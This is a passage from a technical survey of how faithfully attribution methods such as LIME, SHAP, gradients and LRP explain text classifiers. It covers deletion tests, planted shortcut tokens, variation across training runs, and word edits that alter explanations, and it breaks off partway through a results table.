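For texts of up to 12 words, they can find both limits by trying every order. For longer texts, they use a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah. They report that rescaling can change which models appear to have the most faithful explanations. It can't change which of two explanations scores better for a single text and model, but it can change which scores better on average over many texts, because it alters how much each text counts.

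Rescaled scores still need a random baseline. In the toy models, a random order scores 0.5 on the new scale for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, but 0.33 for $f_3$ and 0.67 for $f_4$. A score of 0.6 is therefore better than chance for one model and worse for another.

Edin and colleagues list Hase and colleagues' study among eleven whose comparisons between models may mislead. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactual training, and found that comprehensiveness was usually lower after counterfactual training, by up to 24 points for random search. They attribute this to the ordinary models being easier to push to extreme outputs with strange inputs. Another possible reason is that training on random fragments teaches a model to use whatever evidence is left, which would make it more like $f_3$ and lower the best possible comprehensiveness.

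Their exhaustive search on short SST-2 sentences allows a rough check. The highest possible comprehensiveness was 56.3 with ordinary training and 49.3 with counterfactual training, while LIME scored 52.4 and 45.8. LIME reached 93% of the maximum both times, so its score fell by almost seven points because the maximum fell, not because LIME got worse at finding the important words in these sentences. Knowing the maximum would also help explain why LIME barely beat random deletion on FastText, since a low maximum would mean that no choice of three words could have done much better.

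### Filling the gaps with natural text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid broken sentences by having a second language model replace the important words. They mask the 10% of a text's tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the second model fills the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. If the attribution is good, changing the label should take fewer replacements than when the words are chosen at random.

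The researchers used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, as classifiers. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other only follows general instructions. To check whether the altered texts were unusual, the researchers measured the probability each version assigned to them, and counted a text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For the general version, at least 93% of the texts with placeholders in place of words were out of distribution, compared with 20% to 81% of the texts with deleted words and 1% to 11% of the editors' texts.

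For the fine-tuned version, almost none of the altered texts exceeded the test's threshold, whichever method altered them. Deleting words may therefore be a smaller problem for fine-tuned classifiers than the argument so far suggests. However, the test only measures how improbable a text is to the model, and a text the model finds probable can still get an arbitrary label.

These are the average percentages of tokens they had to mask for the fine-tuned version, with the smallest of three editors. A lower percentage is better.

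| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

SHAP and integrated gradients did no better than random words. On the news topics, no method beat random words by more than two points. The limit of 50% hides some differences, because a text that would have needed 90% counts the same as one that needed 50%. The test also used only 200 examples per dataset. It approximated integrated gradients with five steps along the line from the baseline to the input, whereas Hase and colleagues allowed 498, so the poor result for integrated gradients may be due more to this approximation than to the method.

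The ranking of the methods is nearly the reverse of what Zhou and Shah found. The size of the gradient was the weakest of their five standard methods, but here it is among the best. This may be partly because the models differ, but the tests differ too. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to a word's vector, which are closer to swapping the word for another than to deleting it. Zhou and Shah prove an extreme case of a method matching its test, in which leave-one-out always gets the best possible result on two published measures because they also remove one word at a time. But leave-one-out also beat random words without that advantage, when Jin and colleagues changed words to near-synonyms and when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rewrote them, though Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found a difference of only about two points on the news topics.

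## Planted meaningless words as a test of explanations

Deletion tests can't settle which words a classifier "used", because there is no agreed definition of "used". Planted words avoid this problem. Suppose an experimenter inserts the invented token "#1" into some of the training texts and labels those texts "positive". If the trained classifier then labels "the film was #1 dull and slow" as positive, "#1" must be the reason, since the rest of the sentence is negative. A faithful explanation has to rank "#1" first. The experimenter must first confirm that the classifier learned the rule, because otherwise a low rank for "#1" could be correct.

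### Words declared untrustworthy

Ribeiro and colleagues ran early versions of this test when they introduced LIME. They began with two classifiers simple enough to inspect directly, a logistic regression and a decision tree, each using at most ten words per text. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

For less readable classifiers, the researchers simulated users who had to decide which predictions to trust. The texts were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each positive or negative. They declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, to stand for features like the newsgroup headers that gave away "Atheism". They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing all of these features from the review changed it.

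The simulated user saw an explanation of up to ten words and recognised every untrustworthy one. With LIME, the user removed those words from the explanation's linear model and rejected the classifier's prediction if the linear model's prediction changed. The user applied the same rule to a method that approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and ranks words by that function's gradient. Greedy deletion and a random choice of ten words don't show how much each word contributed, so for these methods the user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

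The score was F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. Over 100 runs, LIME had the highest F1 for all four classifiers on both sets of reviews. Users of the other methods either trusted too many predictions or rejected too many.

Doing better than randomly chosen words means little here. If a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, ten random words will all be trustworthy only $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of the time, so the user rejects about 94% of predictions whatever the classifier did. The gradient method is a fairer comparison because its users followed the same rule as LIME's.

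The simulation assumed that users can spot every untrustworthy word and recalculate a linear model without it, which is more than most readers could do. It also deleted words to decide which predictions were untrustworthy, which probably helped LIME, since LIME builds its explanations from deletions too. The untrustworthy words were chosen at random, so most of them may have had little influence on the classifier. A real shortcut, by contrast, influences the classifier because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it doesn't elsewhere.

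In a second simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues planted ten artificial features, each appearing in 20% of the reviews in one class and 10% in the other. With classes of equal size, two-thirds of the reviews containing a given feature belong to the first class, so the feature is weak but usable evidence. In the test reviews, however, each feature appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. The researchers trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) that differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 in test accuracy. The simulated user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. Over 800 runs, simulated users with LIME chose the better forest more often than those with greedy deletion, while the gradient method was only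 slightly better than guessing.

### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Attribution methods can disagree about a real sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film review, in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling one, all for the same BERT classifier. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

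They therefore planted three kinds of shortcut, using tokens that did not exist in the original data:

- In the single-token shortcut, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- In the token-in-context shortcut, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- In the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens are present and the first one determines the label.

The second and third kinds imitate cues that earlier researchers had found in real classifiers. BERT models trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". But "3" alone doesn't indicate the verdict, and neither do the same words in another order or far apart.

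The researchers built each training set by copying texts from a real dataset, inserting the special tokens at random positions in the copies and labelling the copies according to the rule. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label. The datasets were SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews) and a set of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

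The researchers checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts that all contained the shortcut. An LSTM and BERT each got at least 99.7% right for every dataset and shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so the other words in those texts did not help predict the label. On ordinary test texts, the models trained with shortcuts lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average. In half of the altered texts, the original sentiment would agree with the planted label, so sentiment words might also contribute to the predictions. The researchers therefore also tried texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

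### Which methods found the tokens

If $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut and $D$ the set of test texts, the precision of a method is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

The researchers report the share of the top $k$ places in the ranking that the planted tokens occupy. They also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one has to read to find all the planted tokens. At best, the mean rank equals $k$.

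A token's gradient has one number for each dimension of the token's vector, and these numbers must be combined into a single score. In the table below, "size" is the length of the gradient vector, and "mean" is the average of its numbers. The figures are precisions from the results of Bastings and colleagues, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
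|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
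| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random ranking | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | | | |

No method is best for both models. Gradient times input always finds a single planted token in the LSTM but fails more than half the time in BERT. The size of the gradient is nearly perfect for BERT and mediocre for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Using the mean of the same gradients instead of their size gives poor results, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Some researchers had preferred the mean because its sign can show evidence against a label.

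Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. Integrated gradients explained BERT's use of a single token in long film reviews with a precision of 0.99 when the baseline was the mask token, but only 0.28 when it was the token that pads short texts. On the Wikipedia comments, explaining BERT's probability instead of its log-odds lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.27. LIME's precision on the same comments rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 1.00 with 3,000. For BERT, LIME also usually did better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT's fine-tuning on the task used the "unknown word" token but not the mask token. This explanation fits Hase and colleagues' argument about inputs unlike the training data.

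With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients scored the same on BERT as gradient times input, and 1,000 integration steps did no better than 100. So the five steps Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used may not explain why integrated gradients did so badly in their test, although they tested a different model.

Shortcuts of two tokens are harder to find, and precision alone doesn't show how badly some methods rank them. A method can have a precision near 0.5 by always putting one token at the top and the other far down. In long film reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT's token-in-context shortcut but a mean rank of 97, so a reader would often find one token at once and the other only after reading much of the ranking. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a mean rank of 212 on the same shortcut, worse than the random ranking's 161, so it must have scored one of the two tokens as evidence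 against the label that token helped to determine.

The size of the gradient ranked lowest among the standard methods in Zhou and Shah's deletion test, but it ranks first for BERT in this test, where the tokens that decide the label are known. However, the planted tokens are new to the vocabulary, so a method could rank them highly because they are unusual rather than because they decide the label. A method with this bias would still score well, because every text in the test contained a working shortcut. Explaining predictions for texts that contain only one half of a two-token shortcut could reveal the bias, since that token is just as unusual but has no bearing on the label. Bastings and colleagues also used only one trained model for each setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

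### Flagging words unrelated to the class

Planting words requires control over the training data. When a classifier is already in use, people usually read its explanations and judge whether the highlighted words relate to the label. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) automated that judgement with a program called TOKI, described in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*.

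TOKI first explains the classifier's correct predictions on training texts and collects the important words for each label. It groups words with similar vectors and keeps the groups that are close in meaning to the label's name. Grouping lets it catch indirect relations, such as the link between "extension" and "computer" through "file". The researchers set the cutoff for closeness using about 32,000 pairs of synonyms and as many random pairs. TOKI decides which words are related by a vote across six kinds of word vectors. It then explains a new prediction, adds up the importance of the related words and of the unrelated words, and flags the prediction as untrustworthy if the unrelated total is larger.

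In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a negative Amazon review correctly and with high confidence. LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers removed some of these, the prediction changed to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review changed the prediction to negative. These edits confirm that the odd-looking explanation described a real weakness in the classifier.

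Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on about 8,000 correct predictions, each with a human judgement or something derived from one. They compared it with a simple rule that flags any prediction with confidence below 0.9. The third column in this table, calculated from their counts, gives the accuracy of trusting every prediction.

| Predictions | Number | Trust everything | Confidence rule | TOKI with LIME | Untrustworthy predictions TOKI caught |
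|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 358 | 86.9% | 77.1% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
| Causes of mental health problems | 1,945 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 90.8% | 64.0% | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| Software bug reports | 2,232 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 68.9% |
| Six mixed datasets | 245 | 92.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

TOKI beats the confidence rule on every dataset, by an average of about 16 percentage points. These figures don't support the "142% higher accuracy" claimed in the paper's abstract. Trusting every prediction is a stronger baseline because most of the predictions are trustworthy. It matches TOKI on the mixed datasets and beats it on the bug reports, where only 45 of 2,232 predictions are untrustworthy. TOKI caught about 31 of those 45 but also wrongly flagged about 80 others. TOKI is useful because it finds about two-thirds to three-quarters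 of the untrustworthy predictions, whereas trusting everything finds none.

Confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were untrustworthy. Between 2% and 29% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were untrustworthy, depending on the dataset, while 51% to 92% of the less confident ones were trustworthy. A classifier that has learned a strong shortcut is likely to give high confidence when the shortcut is present.

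These labels measure plausibility, however. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and its explanation looks reasonable, and TOKI can only be as good as the explanation it is given. If the toy classifier relies on "film" but a poor explanation highlights "dull" and "slow" instead, TOKI will rate the prediction trustworthy, and so would a human judge. For the hate-speech and mental-health data, the labels come from comparing the model's explanation with words that people had marked, so the labels themselves depend on an explanation method. Planting a meaningless token in the same classifiers would show how often TOKI rates a prediction trustworthy when it depends on that token.

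### Inserting a sentiment word

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, looked for a known cause inside the network instead of among the input words. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a sparse autoencoder. This second network expresses the model's internal vector as a combination of a few of 32,768 components, which they call features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing. A simple classifier predicted a review's sentiment from these features with 76% accuracy, and SHAP scored how much each feature contributed.

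The researchers then edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. In 100 pairs, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no sentiment words. In another 100, they deleted the only sentiment word. Components whose activity changed between the two versions counted as carrying the edit, and the test was whether SHAP scored them above randomly chosen others. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed component scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

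SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted words and 0.520 for deleted ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suspect that deleting a word changes many components slightly, so none stands out.

Part of the difference may arise because SHAP scored the components at the last token of the sentence, where the added clause always was, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. The 0.792 is also weaker evidence that SHAP explains individual predictions than it seems, because SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, which give the same ranking for every sentence, reached 0.792 as well. The sentence's own scores did better on a second measure, which compared them with how much of the edit's effect disappeared when the researchers switched off each component. Their correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the averaged scores.

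The inserted word is meaningful, and nobody added it to the training data to determine a label, so it is not a planted feature in the strict sense. The study still gives a reason for caution about checking one explanation method against another. With a small neural network as the sentiment classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient method agreed moderately to strongly about which components mattered (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their scores corresponded poorly to what happened when the researchers altered those components.

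### Cues that nobody suspects

People who plant a token know what to look for in an explanation, but a developer usually has to notice that something is wrong without knowing the cue in advance. An explanation method that exposes "#1" may therefore not help a developer find subtler cues. An explanation can also highlight the right words without revealing the rule that connects them. If it highlights both tokens of an ordered pair, for example, the reader still has to work out that their order matters.

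The most encouraging evidence for text comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to improve the "Christianity" and "Atheism" classifier. Despite its high accuracy on newsgroup messages, it correctly classified only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. The workers saw explanations of ten messages at a time and marked words to remove, without knowing that the web pages existed. After three rounds of removing words and retraining, they had removed an average of 200 words, and accuracy on the web pages had risen. Nobody had warned them about particular words, but "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. An actor's name in a film review would be harder to dismiss, since it might well be informative about the film.

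Results for images are much less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs. A model counted as relying on the planted signal if adding it changed more than 85% of other predictions to the matching label. Attributions could reveal the signal if it was visible and the researchers already knew what it was, but they worked less well for the blur.

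To imitate a developer who doesn't know the signal, the researchers compared explanations of a spoiled model and a normal one on images without the signal. The explanations did not reliably distinguish the two models. This isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations, though. If a classifier that has learned the shortcut "#1" is given "the film was dull and slow", it has to rely on the ordinary words, and a faithful explanation will show that. Such an explanation can reveal the shortcut only on a text that contains it.

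Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions sometimes highlighted the planted signal for a normal model that did not depend on it, an error that does count against the methods. A developer who saw such a highlight might try to repair a model that was working properly. The same could happen with the odd tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in text.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the problem when they had not been warned about possible signals. When they had been warned, only the method that tests for a concept the user names in advance helped, and only when the signal was visible.

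A well-known result from the LIME paper seems to contradict this, but the explanations in that study mostly helped with a cue that was already easy to suspect. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Before the students saw explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12, nearly half, mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is easy to see, and the ten predictions included a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky.

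*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It measures how much the explanations of a model with a shortcut differ from those of a model without one. A difference shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a developer with only one model has no clean model to compare it with and still has to recognise what is wrong.

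*UNMASK* (2026) describes a newer method that searches for the cues directly. A language model proposes surface patterns that a text classifier might be using and writes a small program to detect each one. After a statistical check, the system makes minimal edits to remove a pattern from texts and keeps the patterns whose removal changes the prediction. Users don't have to suspect a particular cue beforehand or notice it among highlighted words, but the method can find only patterns that the language model proposes and can express as a program.

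## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

Someone who reads an explanation to learn what a classifier relies on will probably assume that the same text with the same label gives the same important words. Researchers have tested this by changing the random numbers used in training, a few words of the text, or the model's internal workings, while keeping the prediction the same. The explanations often change a good deal. They may still be right, because a model can reach the same label by a different computation, and a faithful explanation must reflect that difference.

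### Two training runs of the same classifier

In a classifier built on BERT, the encoder (BERT itself) is already trained on general text, but the few layers on top that compute the label scores start from random values. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained each of their classifiers twice, changing only the starting values in the top layers.

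They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies labelled by profession), which makes 16 pairs of classifiers. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts. For those texts, the researchers took the top quarter of the tokens from each explanation, $A$ and $B$, and measured their overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

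$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the two sets share a fraction $s$ of their tokens, then $J = s/(2-s)$. A similarity of 0.65 means they share about 79% of their tokens, while two random selections would have a similarity of about 0.14.

The overlap varies widely between texts. One review called a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both versions of one classifier rated it positive. The top six tokens for one version were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two pieces of "deftly". The two lists share only "at" and "yarn", which gives a similarity of 0.20. For another positive review, both versions had the same top five tokens.

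The table gives the averages over all 16 pairs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the researchers compared a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values.

| Method | Two trained versions | Trained version and random top layers | Pairs where the two figures differ by at most 0.10 |
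|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

Zafar and colleagues call the two trained versions almost functionally equivalent and conclude that the methods fail the first test. They rely on Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of *implementation invariance*, which says that two models should get the same explanation if they give the same output for every possible input. But their classifiers only give the same label for most test texts, which is a much weaker condition.

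Suppose a second training run of the first toy classifier gives 1 to "dull" and 2 to "slow", instead of 2 and 1. Both runs label "the film was dull and slow" as negative with a confidence of 0.953, but faithful explanations will rank the two words in opposite orders. The runs are not equivalent, because they label "the film was dull" as negative with a confidence of 0.881 in the first run and 0.731 in the second. Some of the differences that Zafar and colleagues found could be of this kind.

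### A classifier with random top layers

The second test looks more damaging. A classifier with random top layers has not learned which label goes with which text, so its explanations should have little in common with those of a trained classifier. But with the gradient methods, the trained classifier's explanations overlapped about as much with the random classifier's as with those of another trained classifier. SHAP mostly passed. In 15 of the 16 cases, its explanations for the two trained classifiers overlapped more than its explanations for the trained and random ones.

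Zafar and colleagues call the reset classifier "untrained", but they left its encoder alone. This may explain much of the result. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of slopes of the encoder's final vector with respect to token $i$, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the slope of the label's score with respect to that final vector. The token's gradient is then

$$\nabla_i = J_i^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

Resetting the top layers changes only $\mathbf{w}$, which is the same for every token. If the encoder reacts strongly to a token, that token's $J_i$ is large, and its gradient will probably be large whatever $\mathbf{w}$ is. Using only the gradient's size also discards its sign, which would have shown whether the token counted for or against the label. The overlap still casts doubt on reading these scores as reasons for the label, because many of the same tokens score highest when the classifier has not learned the labels.

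Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with the "unknown word" token, starting from the top of each ranking, until the label changed. For BERT on SST-2, they had to replace 22% of the tokens on average with SHAP's ranking and 61% with a random one. When the model's top layers were random, they had to replace 26% with SHAP's ranking and 49% with a random one. They count this as a failure too, because they think explanations of an untrained model should not beat random ones.

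It seems reasonable to expect a faithful explanation to beat a random ranking even when the classifier's top layers are random, because the classifier still computes its output from the words, and some words influence it more than others. A good score on a deletion test is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned its task, and Zafar and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the score for an untrained model as a baseline.

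### Two hundred versions of a news classifier

Two versions of a classifier can show that explanations differ, but measuring how widely they vary takes more. For *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to separate news from opinion in 10,000 articles from the website of RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the top layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training.

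Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. To avoid comparing good models with worse ones, the researchers selected 100 versions with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7%, a range too narrow to establish from the test set that any was better. They explained the predictions with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. LRP uses no random sampling, so any difference between two explanations of the same text must come from the models.

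All the versions gave the same label to each of two news texts of about 50 tokens, but the correlation between their explanations was only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. Identical explanations would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Among the 100 most accurate versions, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.42. On another news text, the explanations for two versions highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for a third highlighted nouns for political actors, such as the words for "parties" and "government". Both patterns could be real cues, since news reports quote people and describe what governments do.

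Bogaert and colleagues argue that showing only one of these explanations is partly arbitrary when there is no reason to prefer one version, and that researchers should describe how the explanations are distributed. This takes a lot of computing time. Although their model is small by current standards, training 200 versions takes about 27 hours, with two passes through the training data per version and four minutes per pass.

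They also tried a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training always arrives at the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but its accuracy was 88.9%. The researchers then looked for words that ranked among the hundred most important in at least five of ten CamemBERT versions, and built nine more features from the patterns they noticed. With these features, the logistic regression's accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8% to 80.6%. The patterns shared by CamemBERT's versions therefore seem informative, even though a single version's explanation is an unreliable guide to the others.

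The correlations come from two texts, one explanation method and one task, and the researchers say that other tasks may be less sensitive to chance. They also leave open whether the explanations vary because they are unfaithful. Another possible reason is that scores for single tokens are too simple to describe a model that uses combinations of tokens.

### A label that depends on one name

In a later study, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) controlled what the models had to learn. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences, with the name "John" in one class and "James" in its place in the other. They fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models on these sentences with different seeds and selected 100, all with perfect accuracy.

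To measure stability, the researchers correlated each model's LRP explanation of a text with the average explanation from the other models, then averaged the results. The score was close to 1, and only the name received high relevance. Each sentence contained only one cue, so the explanations could hardly differ. When the researchers shuffled the words of every sentence before training, stability fell slightly but significantly for nearly all of the 80 texts they tested.

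In another version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that the label depended only on whether "John" was present. The models still reached perfect accuracy, but stability fell to about 0.7 for the class without "John". A faithful explanation for that class would be that "John" is absent, but a method that scores the words in a text cannot highlight a missing one. LRP instead spreads the relevance over words that do not matter. The highest scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

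The 0.7 looks much better than the correlations for the French news texts, but the measures differ. If the explanations of $m$ models all correlate with one another at $r$ and vary by the same amount, each one's correlation with the average of the others is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/(m-1)}}$$

With 100 models, a score of 0.7 means that individual explanations correlate at about 0.5. The two French texts would score about 0.34 and 0.61 on the same scale, so explanations of a perfectly learned rule about one missing name are only somewhat more stable than those of the second French text.

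The Loncour study also compared two realistic tasks: sorting abstracts into astrophysics and number theory, and separating French news from opinion. Stability differed more between these tasks than between the classes or between normal and shuffled sentences. The researchers suspect that vocabulary separates the two sciences more clearly, while recognizing opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. The tasks also differed in language and text length, so this remains a guess.

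### Searching for edits that change the explanation

An explanation can also change when the model stays the same and someone edits the text. *TextExplanationFooler*, a program by Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searches for the worst case. If $A(s)$ is the attribution for a text $s$, and $d$ is a distance between attributions, they define the robustness of the explanation as

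$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}}\, d\bigl[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\bigr]$$

where $\tilde{s}$ ranges over edited versions that get the same label and stay close to the original in meaning. A search cannot try every version, so the true robustness may be lower than the program finds.

The researchers tested explanations based on gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each token. They covered five datasets and six kinds of network, from older ones such as LSTMs to BERT and RoBERTa. As a baseline, they replaced randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms. In every case, the search lowered the correlation between the original and new explanations more than random edits did. Most of its advantage came from choosing the right synonym rather than the right word to replace. Edits found for one model or explanation method also worked on others better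 than random edits did, but not as well as edits made for them.

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful, since similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. But the edited texts are not always similar to the originals. In one news report about Romanians pitching a base location to Rumsfeld, editing changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton". The correlation between the explanations before and after editing is −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the label "World" only falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The new name changes a fact in the report, and a classifier might well process it differently.

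Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar search in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. They report that the rank correlation between explanations fell by over 20% when they changed fewer than 10% of the words on average. For the random baseline, they chose among possible edits without looking at the explanations. These are the rank correlations on SST-2 with up to 10% of the words changed, where 1 means the ranking stayed the same. The last classifier is a BERT model trained to withstand edits meant to change its label.

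| Classifier | Integrated gradients, search | Integrated gradients, random | LIME, search | LIME, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| BERT, trained against attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Random edits alone lowered the correlation by 19% to 28%, about the size of the headline figure. The search lowered it by 35% to 47%, so around half of that drop would have occurred without any intent to mislead. This makes the result less alarming as an attack but more relevant to ordinary use, because people reword texts all the time.

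Training against attacks did not protect the explanations. On news topics, the rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.38 for the BERT trained this way (0.63 with random edits) and 0.81 for DistilBERT (0.86 with random edits). Sinha and colleagues did not include an ordinary BERT of the same size, so it isn't clear whether the training made the explanations less stable or BERT's were less stable to begin with.

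Their examples also show how much can change while the label stays the same. DistilBERT labels "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with a confidence of 0.98. Three replacements turn the text into "a occasionally exasperating flick" and lower the confidence to 0.57. The log-odds of "negative" fall from 3.9 to 0.3, so over nine-tenths of the net evidence is gone, and an explanation that stayed the same would be suspicious. But falling confidence cannot account for all the results, because RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four replacements, and its explanations changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

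### LIME's own variation

LIME bases each explanation on randomly altered copies of a text, so its explanations can differ even when the text and the model stay the same. In an experiment that edits the text and reruns LIME, this variation looks like an effect of the edit. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) therefore measured the variation first. They compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 copies with reference explanations based on 5,000, the default. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for short texts from a gender-bias dataset and 71.5% for long film reviews. LIME generally needs more copies to estimate the effect of each word in a longer text.

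They criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 copies, which exaggerates LIME's instability, and for changing the most important words, which naturally changes the explanation. Their own program, *XAIFooler*, is not allowed to replace the words that ranked highest in the original explanation. It replaces up to 10% of the words, or three in short texts, and searches for the replacements that change the ranking most, giving more weight to changes near the top.

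In one example, a patient describes a rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" doesn't alter the symptoms described or the prediction, but it moves "joint" from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

The next table shows the share of the top words that stayed at the top, averaged from their results for DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. They counted the top five words for film reviews, the top three for symptoms and the top two for the gender-bias texts.

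| Dataset | Average length in tokens | No edit | Random edits | XAIFooler |
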